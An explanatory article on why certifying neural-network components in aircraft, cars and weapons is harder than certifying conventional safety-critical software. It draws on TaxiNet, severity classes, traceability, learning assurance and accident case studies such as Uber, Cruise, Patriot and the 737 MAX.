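# Certifying deep learning in cyber-physical systems: why it is hard and what it costs compared with conventional safety-critical software

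## What certification asks of software that controls machines

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world. Examples include aircraft flight controls, automatic braking in cars and warehouse robots. In each, a sensor measures something, a program computes a response, and a motor, valve or brake carries it out. Errors in such programs can kill people, so an airliner cannot enter passenger service without certification, an authority's formal finding that a system meets the safety rules for its use. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification more broadly, as a third party's written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. Under this definition, the requirements must be specified before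 a product can be certified.

Developers of conventional software write down what the program must do, write code to do it, and check the code against that description. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from a neural network trained on data. During training, a computer runs the network on example inputs, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the difference. No person writes the rule that the network ends up following. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), commercial aircraft still contained no artificial intelligence in 2024, even in their entertainment systems.

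### A network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system designed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis, for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

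A small version of the network shows how pixels become a steering command. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s, with one picture per second. Their software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to grey, divides it into 128 squares and averages the brightest pixels in each. That leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The network passes these through three layers containing 32 units in all. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last layer combines the units' outputs into a cross-track error *d*, in metres, and a heading error *θ*, in degrees. The rudder command *r* then follows from a fixed formula:

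*r* = 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*

An aircraft that is 2 m off the line and pointing 5° away from it gets a steering command of 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The aircraft turns a little, the camera takes its next picture from the new position, and the calculation repeats.

Industrial versions are much larger. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, though a classical controller still does the steering. The task remains a standard research problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reproduces it with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft.

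### How the severity of a failure sets the target

Approval of a conventional system starts with a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Each bad outcome, called a failure condition, is put into one of five severity classes, and the class determines how often the condition may occur. The classes and rates below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for large transport aeroplanes. The last column gives the assurance level, which is the rigour the authority demands of a component. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the same scale, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect.

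| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
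| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

In an appendix, the FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all system-related catastrophes together. Because analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each a rate of one in a billion hours. The FAA still treats the number as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement. Meeting it is never enough alone, and no single failure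 may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

The rule covers taxiing as well as flight, so the taxiing aircraft can be placed on this scale too. *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), published by CATA, a joint working body of the United States, European, Brazilian and Canadian authorities, sets minimum classes for an aircraft that leaves the runway or taxiway: at least major up to 30 knots, at least hazardous from 30 to 60 knots, and catastrophic above 60 knots. The simulated Caravan moves at about 10 knots. It is smaller than the aeroplanes these rules govern, but on their scale its steering function would start at major, with a target of at most one excursion in 100,000 flight hours and assurance level C. The class could be higher, because speed is only one input and the worst effect determines the classification.

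A learned component can have a lower assurance level than the most critical functions in the aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard table for a vision-based landing system. In that table, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and requires level A, while failure to detect the runway is major and requires level C. The runway detector is a small part of a larger system, and conventional safety layers bound and monitor its output.

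Rates of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, and software does neither. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a component no longer functions as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but engineers cannot look up a failure rate for them. For simple systems, engineers used to find errors by testing everything the system could do. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors. The required rigour rises with the severity of the possible harm. A level A program therefore comes with more evidence about how developers built and checked it than a program at a lower level, but usually with no measured failure rate. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, level A has the most objectives and level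 E has none, and for some objectives the person who checks an item must not be the person who produced it.

### From requirement to code to test

Engineers draw the development process as a V. The left arm goes down from the functions of the whole aircraft to the requirements of each system, then to the requirements of each piece of software, its design and its code. The right arm goes up through tests of the code, the assembled system and the aircraft. Each test checks the requirement at the same level on the left.

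Four documents govern most of this work, two in aviation and two on the road:

- ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, including the assignment of assurance levels.
- DO-178C sets the objectives that airborne software must meet at each level, and the evidence for them.
- ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts of a road vehicle malfunction.
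- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that a road vehicle can create when nothing has malfunctioned.

None of these standards is a law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), for example, recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but allows others. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for the assigned level.

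Much of DO-178C's force comes from traceability, the documented link from each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. Suppose that a conventional instrument, say a satellite receiver, supplies the taxiing aircraft's cross-track and heading errors. At the top of the V stands the requirement to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Control engineers work out a steering rule that achieves this and record it as a software requirement: the function shall output a rudder command equal to 0.015 times the cross-track error in metres plus 0.008 times the heading error in degrees. A programmer implements it in one line:

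`r = 0.015 * d + 0.008 * theta`

A tester calculates from the requirement, without looking at the code, that inputs of 2 m and 5° should give 0.07, then runs the program. If the programmer has typed 0.08 for 0.008, the program returns 0.43 and the test fails. The file now holds a requirement, a line of code, a test and a result, each with a reference to the others.

Reviewers also trace code back to requirements. If a reviewer finds a second line of code that halves the command above a certain speed, a requirement should account for it. If none does, someone must either write and justify one or remove the line. Tracing in both directions lets the applicant show that the program does what the requirements specify and contains nothing else.

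If the camera and the network replace the satellite receiver, the steering line keeps its requirement and its test. For the network, an engineer can write a top-level requirement, perhaps that it shall estimate the cross-track error to within half a metre. The next step down the V should state how, but the engineer cannot write this out in full, because it would mean specifying which patterns of pixels amount to a centreline in rain, at dusk, or under old tyre marks. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, discusses this case. Nobody can define every possible appearance of a runway in text or in a model, so developers collect images and rely on the data to complete the requirement.

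The code at the bottom of the V consists of ordinary loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. A tester can check every line, but the same loops would recognise handwriting if someone loaded different weights, so the behaviour that matters for safety lies in the weights. No requirement specifies that a particular weight should be, say, 0.21, no test has that value as its expected result, and a reviewer cannot tell whether the weight is essential or surplus. The chain from requirement to code to test therefore breaks at the weights, in both directions.

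Durand and colleagues attribute the break in traceability between requirements and weights partly to size, since many networks have millions of parameters and different inputs activate different subsets of them. But size cannot be the whole explanation. The layout that Julian and colleagues describe works out to only about 750 weights and constants, and reading all of them would not help anyone match one to a requirement.

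Good test results do not make up for missing traceability either. Julian and colleagues ran their small network through 400 simulated taxi runs, under four kinds of cloud and between 9 am and 3 pm, starting up to 5 m off the line. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than 1.015 m from the centre. These results are evidence about those conditions. An applicant with conventional software would have the same results and also an account of why each line of the program is there. For a learned component, that account has to be replaced by learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model.

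### Three ways to be unsafe

Harm can result when a part breaks, such as when a camera cable works loose or a steering actuator jams. Failure rates, duplicate parts and ISO 26262 all address this kind of harm, and the risk is about the same for learned and conventional systems.

Software can also depart from its requirements, for example when a programmer types 0.08 instead of 0.008. The error is in the program and doesn't come from wear, so a second computer running the same program would repeat it. The reviews and tests that DO-178C requires are meant to find such errors before the aircraft flies.

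Software can meet its requirements and still do something nobody intended. A conventional steering function that follows the centreline perfectly will drive into a baggage cart standing on it if no one wrote a requirement about obstacles. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of harm. Tambon and colleagues consider the standard directly relevant to machine learning because an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

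Fremont and colleagues found that an early version of TaxiNet tracked the centreline well at noon but erratically on cloudless afternoons, although the runway was bright and clear in the images. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it as the day went on. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs, giving the handwritten controller the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the specification, so the fault lay entirely with the network.

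No part had broken in those runs, but the aircraft breached its top-level requirement by straying more than 1.5 m from the centreline. In conventional software, an investigator would trace that breach down the V to a faulty line of code or a gap in the requirements. The FAA's term "error" covers both. In the network, the investigator finds no faulty line to correct, only loops that multiplied and added correctly and weights that no requirement describes. The developers learned that they needed a requirement about shadows only after the aircraft had strayed.

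## Judging how serious unintended operation would be

Unintended operation is any action of a system that its designers and operators did not intend, whether or not a part has broken. In a hazard analysis, assessors rate such an action by its worst plausible outcome. The rating is the same whether the action results from an actuator jamming, a programmer mistyping a number or a neural network producing a wrong output from an image. An assessor can therefore rate TaxiNet's afternoon wandering without knowing that a shadow caused it.

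How serious unintended operation would be depends mostly on how much energy the wrong action releases, how fast the harm develops, whether a person can step in, whether the machine has a safe way to stop, and whether every machine in the fleet shares the fault.

### From a wrong action to a rating

A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A Caravan of 3,600 kg taxiing at 5 m/s carries 45 kilojoules (kJ). A robotaxi of 2,200 kg at 29 m/s (65 mph) carries about 925 kJ, twenty times as much, although it is lighter. A five-tonne combat aircraft at 250 m/s carries about 156,000 kJ, and a bomb with 90 kg of explosive adds more than twice that. But small energies can still kill at close quarters. A ten-tonne truck at walking pace carries only 11 kJ, which is enough to crush a soldier against a wall.

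Speed also affects how much time there is to correct an error. If a steering error turns the Caravan 5° away from the centreline, the aircraft drifts sideways at 0.44 m/s. It exceeds Boeing's 1.5 m limit after about three and a half seconds and reaches the edge of a 30 m runway after about half a minute. A car at 65 mph with the same error drifts at 2.5 m/s. If it has 0.9 m of free lane on each side, it enters the next lane in under 0.4 seconds.

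ISO 26262, the road standard for malfunctions, makes human intervention part of the rating. Engineers combine the severity of an injury, how often the driving situation arises, and how many drivers could avoid the harm into an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest (the reverse of the aviation scale). For a fault that could kill and could occur in everyday driving, the function needs level B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and level D if fewer than 90% could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the rating by two levels even when the fault is the same.

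US military programmes use the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, which pairs the severity of the harm with the amount of control the software has. Software that can cause a catastrophe with nobody able to intervene gets the most rigorous of five levels of checking, while software that only informs an operator of the same hazard gets the third most rigorous. One death is enough for harm to count as catastrophic, which is a lower threshold than in civil aviation.

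A safe stop is a state the machine can reach and hold without causing new harm. Braking is usually enough for the Caravan if no other aircraft needs the runway, but stopping a car in a freeway lane just replaces one hazard with another.

Severity classes describe what one machine does, so the assessor has to consider the fleet separately. A worn brake hose endangers one car, but machines that share a program can all repeat the same mistake when they encounter the same scene. In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the company knows what to correct, it can also correct every vehicle with one update.

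The table applies the five questions to four machines. The masses, speeds and ratings are illustrative, and a real assessment would start from a particular design.

| Question | Taxiing aircraft | Robotaxi on a freeway | Robotic truck near soldiers | Armed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 45 kJ (3.6 t at 5 m/s) | 925 kJ (2.2 t at 29 m/s) | 125 kJ (10 t at 5 m/s) | 156,000 kJ (5 t at 250 m/s), plus weapons |
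| Time before harm | About half a minute to the runway edge | Under half a second to the next lane | A second or two if people stand close | Seconds after weapon release |
| Can a person step in? | Yes, a pilot with brakes | No driver; remote staff are too slow | Only if someone sees the danger and can reach a stop control | Only while the radio link works, and usually only before release |
| Safe stop? | Yes, if clear of other traffic | Partly; other cars may hit it | Usually, except under fire | None in flight |
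| Shared fault? | Every aircraft with the same network | Whole fleet | Whole fleet | Whole fleet, and an enemy can trigger it |
| Plausible starting class | Major (civil aviation) | Level D (ISO 26262) | Catastrophic (military standard) | Catastrophic, with the least human control |

### What combat changes

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback is another manoeuvre, such as circling or returning to base, which needs working navigation and control. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) uses a camera-based system that guides air-to-air refuelling as a case study. A tanker crew that distrusts the guidance can break off the contact, but neither aircraft can stop while someone investigates. The problem is worse for weapons, because no fallback can recall a bomb after its release.

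An enemy can also make a failure rate measured in testing a poor guide to how often a network will fail in use. The shadow that misled TaxiNet moved with the sun, so testers could estimate how often it caused errors by sampling different times of day. An opponent who finds a paint pattern that hides a truck from a network is likely to use it on every truck. Engineers call a difference between training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. In combat, someone may choose the shift because it defeats the network, and a failure that was rare in testing can become routine within days.

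Developers have little data to prepare for this. Air combat is rare, whereas a taxi fleet records ordinary streets every day, and opponents hide their equipment and change their methods once they have seen a new weapon. Capdevila Llompart contrasts the standardised, often routine missions of civil aviation with military work such as evasive manoeuvres and target identification, and finds that military efforts to adapt certification to machine learning lag behind civil ones.

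Most uncrewed weapons still depend on a human operator connected by radio. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most of these machines crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. Armies therefore want machines that can finish the mission alone. If such a weapon loses its link, it keeps operating without a person who can stop a wrong action. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses the V2U, a Russian munition that reportedly works without a radio link. CSIS is inconsistent about how far autonomy has advanced. *Defining Autonomy* judges that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the weapon itself, with Russia closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

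CSIS also describes software that operates above the level of the individual drone, merging sensor feeds, assigning targets and directing many weapons at once. It wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software. The proposal makes sense for assessing severity, since one wrong target assignment could send many working weapons to the wrong place.

### "Unintended engagements" in US policy

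The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile that destroys its intended target can therefore produce an unintended engagement if it also destroys a nearby clinic.

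The Pentagon defines "failure" much more broadly than civil aviation does. Its definition includes software errors, which the FAA keeps separate from failures, as well as human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, degraded communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If a decoy fools a learned component, the system has failed, so developers have to account for the enemy's conduct.

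The directive sets no numerical limit comparable to the FAA's one in a billion flight hours. Developers must make unintended engagements rare enough, and their effects small enough, to be acceptable in a weapon that still accomplishes its mission. The directive expressly rules out minimizing the risk by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the corresponding duty concerns testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles.

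Several rules limit the damage from a wrong action. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If it has lost its link, it can only break off. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Somebody must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

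Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the robotic truck in the table, although the truck could easily kill the soldiers around it.

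The definitions above come from the January 2023 version. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so readers who rely on the exact wording should check for a later revision. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) warned the secretary of defense in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risk if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

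### Accidents with automated vehicles

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at about 44 mph. At that speed the car would travel 110 m in 5.6 seconds, but hard braking could have stopped it in about 28 m.

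The software classified the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an imminent collision but waited one second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

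The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on her to intervene, but people find it hard to keep watching the road during long stretches of uneventful automated driving.

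On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to respond to a side collision by moving the car out of the traffic lane.

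So the routine for reaching a safe stop caused much of the harm. The software pulled the car over because it had misclassified the collision, and pulling over is sensible after a scrape but disastrous with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

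According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that three Waymo cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The freeway entries caused no known injuries, but the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026, and Waymo then halted its freeway service across the country.

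Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo attributed this to "unusual circumstances" without publishing a more exact cause, and it had not finished a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

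An assessor rates severity by the possible outcome and gives little credit for the absence of injuries. People work on foot in construction zones, and a car at freeway speed can kill several of them. Repeated failures also matter. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that by June 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into these zones. Claims Journal describes a similar pattern with stopped school buses, where most of the violations under federal investigation took place after Waymo had sent out an update meant to prevent them.

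The published record on new naval drones is thinner and comes mainly from journalists. Reuters reported in August 2025 on a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, vaulting over its deck. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software. If that is right, part of the trouble arose at the interface between two suppliers' programs, where conventional systems also fail.

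### Accidents with conventional software

Patriot is a US air defence system whose hand-written software classifies radar tracks and recommends or launches missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the system had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The stored criteria for such missiles were so broad that a descending aircraft could match them. The Tornado's electronic identification signal did not register, and the battery lacked a link that would have shown its crew the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18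 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the campaign in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The report criticised the identification equipment, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic operating practice that trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at the defended areas, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. At that ratio, even a system with a very low false-alarm rate will mistake some friendly aircraft for targets.

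The Boeing 737 MAX shows how deadly a mistaken severity rating can be. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, but it read only one of the two available sensors. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

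MCAS did what its requirements specified. The error was in Boeing's hazard analysis, which rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The NTSB examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had not included the false sensor reading, so they left out the many other warnings that the two crews faced. A US House committee later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Under the FAA's single-failure rule, a catastrophic rating would have barred MCAS from depending on one sensor.

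The accidents killed 346 people and kept the aircraft out of US service for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA's evaluators. That sum included $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families, so it partly overlaps with the earlier estimate.

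### What learning adds

None of the official findings in these cases attributes the failure to a network's weights. Recognising a pedestrian is the sort of task that engineers give to a learned component, but in Tempe the NTSB traced the fatal steps to people's choices: the discarded history, the missing provision for jaywalkers and the one-second delay. Cruise's car followed a programmed response to an impact that had been wrongly classified. In Tempe, over Kuwait and in both Boeing accidents, designers or managers also overestimated what a person could do in the time available. A system with a learned component can fail in all of these ways too.

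Official reports may understate the part that learning played, because faults written by people are easier to find and publish. Investigators can read code, design documents and meeting notes, but they cannot read a network's learned weights in the same way. Waymo has not disclosed whether its freeway problem lies in a network, in handwritten rules or in both.

Learning does add uncertainty about when the wrong action will occur. Engineers misjudged the consequences of MCAS acting, but they could list the conditions under which it would act, which were flaps up, autopilot off and sensor angle above a threshold. Nobody can list the equivalent conditions for TaxiNet. In *Computing on the Fly*, a workshop report on civilian drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that a network may respect a constraint throughout training and break it in a new situation. An assessor therefore has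 to assume that the worst output could come at the worst moment, unless something outside the network prevents it.

Correcting a neural network is also harder for the same reason. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event, and reviewers could check those changes line by line. Retraining a network changes many weights at once, so correcting how it handles shadows may disrupt how it behaves in rain.

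Butler and colleagues add that a deep learning model may give different outputs for identical inputs. That is true of some systems, but it does not explain TaxiNet, because a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image when run in the same way on the same hardware. The practical problem is that a camera on a moving aircraft almost never takes the same picture twice. In fleets, coordination methods that work in simulation may also cause real drones to oscillate or block one another, whether or not learning is involved.

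### The harm from waiting

Human operators also act in unintended ways, and an authority that holds back a safer machine leaves them in charge. Crashes killed 40,901 people on US roads in 2023. If machines 10% safer than people had driven every mile, about 4,100 fewer people would have died. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of their scenarios, introducing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars improved with use.

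The argument for driverless cars depends on their being safer than human drivers on the same roads, as Waymo says its cars are. It also depends on scale, since a fleet that drives 1% of the miles would have saved about 41 people in 2023. An average can hide a change in the kind of accident, because human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, while a faulty update reaches a whole fleet overnight. A regulator can accept this argument and still keep driverless cars off freeways until they can recognise a closed lane, which is close to what California did.

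CSIS makes a military version of the argument, warning that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. The Patriot batteries that killed three friendly airmen also defended troops against ballistic missiles, and switching them off would have exposed those troops. But commanders had choices between full trust and withdrawal, including better identification equipment, narrower criteria for automatic classification and a slower firing process for targets that might be aircraft.

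Automating taxiing offers much less benefit. Trained pilots already steer the aircraft, and straying from the centreline at 10 knots rarely kills anyone. Delaying TaxiNet's approval would cost money and cause inconvenience, so an authority can wait for better evidence.

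## Stating what the system must do, in requirements and in data

No written requirement can cover every way a runway centreline might look, so developers use images to complete the requirement "recognise the centreline". The images might show worn paint or a wet strip that reflects the sky, and developers label each one with the correct distance. These labelled images help specify what the system must do, as written requirements do for conventional software, so any mistakes in the images or labels make the specification wrong.

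In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied this idea to a hypothetical system that reads airport signs through an aircraft's camera. They required the system to recognise signs less than 75 m away and to respond within 500 milliseconds. From these targets they derived requirements for the network, such as finding signs 10 to 30 pixels high with a precision above 95%. They also treated the training images as software requirements, and peer reviewers checked the images for accuracy and consistency as they would check written requirements.

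The written requirements gave no numbers for "normal lighting conditions." The team also defined precision as the share of real signs that the network finds, which most engineers call recall. A network could pass that test while also marking every billboard as a sign, so the team added images of other objects with text on them.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls the evidence for such a component learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported the agency's view that assurance has to shift to the data and the learning, and that the hardest part is guaranteeing that training on samples carries over to unseen data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes the full definition, which covers all the planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that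 the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, copes with new data and withstands disturbances. EASA's concept paper on the subject is non-binding guidance, and EASA (2026) has since consulted on a third issue.

### From a V to a W

The V-shaped process used in conventional development has no steps for data or training, so EASA's process adds a second V, forming a W. The first stroke goes down from the requirements through the data to training. The second goes up to a test of the trained model, which developers can run on an ordinary computer before any flight software exists. The third goes down to implementation on the aircraft's computer, and the fourth goes up through tests of the assembled system.

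The process starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system should work. The table lists the steps that are new or different for a learned component.

| Step | Main choices | Evidence an assessor wants | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Places, light, weather, traffic and speeds to include | A list with ranges, linked to how operators will use the aircraft | Crews meet a condition that nobody listed |
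| Data requirements | Number of images for each condition; treatment of rare ones | A count of images against each requirement | A condition with few or no images |
| Collection and labelling | Real or simulated images; source of the correct answers | The origin of each image, and a second person's check of the labels | Labels that disagree, or that all err in one direction |
| Training | Network design, settings, when to stop | Records complete enough to reproduce the network | High scores on training images, lower ones on new images |
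| Model verification | Measures, pass marks, test images | Separate results for each condition | A good average that hides one failing condition |
| Implementation | Processor, programming language, number format | Matching outputs from both computers for the same images | Differences larger than the agreed tolerance |
| Independent checks of data and learning | Who checks, and with which images | A report by people who did not build the network | Test images that also turn up in the training set |

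### Counting the conditions

Suppose that TaxiNet's developers list five conditions that change the camera image: time of day, cloud, wetness of the surface, wear of the paint, and runway. If each has six possible values, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports 51,462 training images and 7,386 test images for the small taxiing network. Those images do not follow this scheme, but if they were spread evenly over the combinations, there would be fewer than seven training images and less than one test image for each.

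At a hundred images per combination, somebody would have to pay to collect and label 777,600 images. Rare events, such as a baggage cart, a dirty lens or an old line showing through the new paint, can each be present or absent, so each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten such events raise that number from 7,776 to almost eight million.

Testers of conventional software often settle for covering every pair of values. The five conditions have 360 such pairs, and each image covers ten, so about 40 images are enough. TaxiNet's shadow problem occurred only on sunny afternoons, so such a test set would have included a cloudless afternoon. But one image probably would not have exposed the erratic steering, and the set could miss a fault that requires three conditions at once.

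The count also depends on which conditions developers think to list. If they divide the day into "light" and "dark", they will never see that afternoons are missing. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) describes how his team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace demonstrated this gap by training a centreline network only on morning images, then running it at four in the afternoon to provoke unsafe behaviour. More systematic ways of deriving the domain can help. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied one to a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier work had for the same use. The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, and nobody can be sure that the new one is complete.

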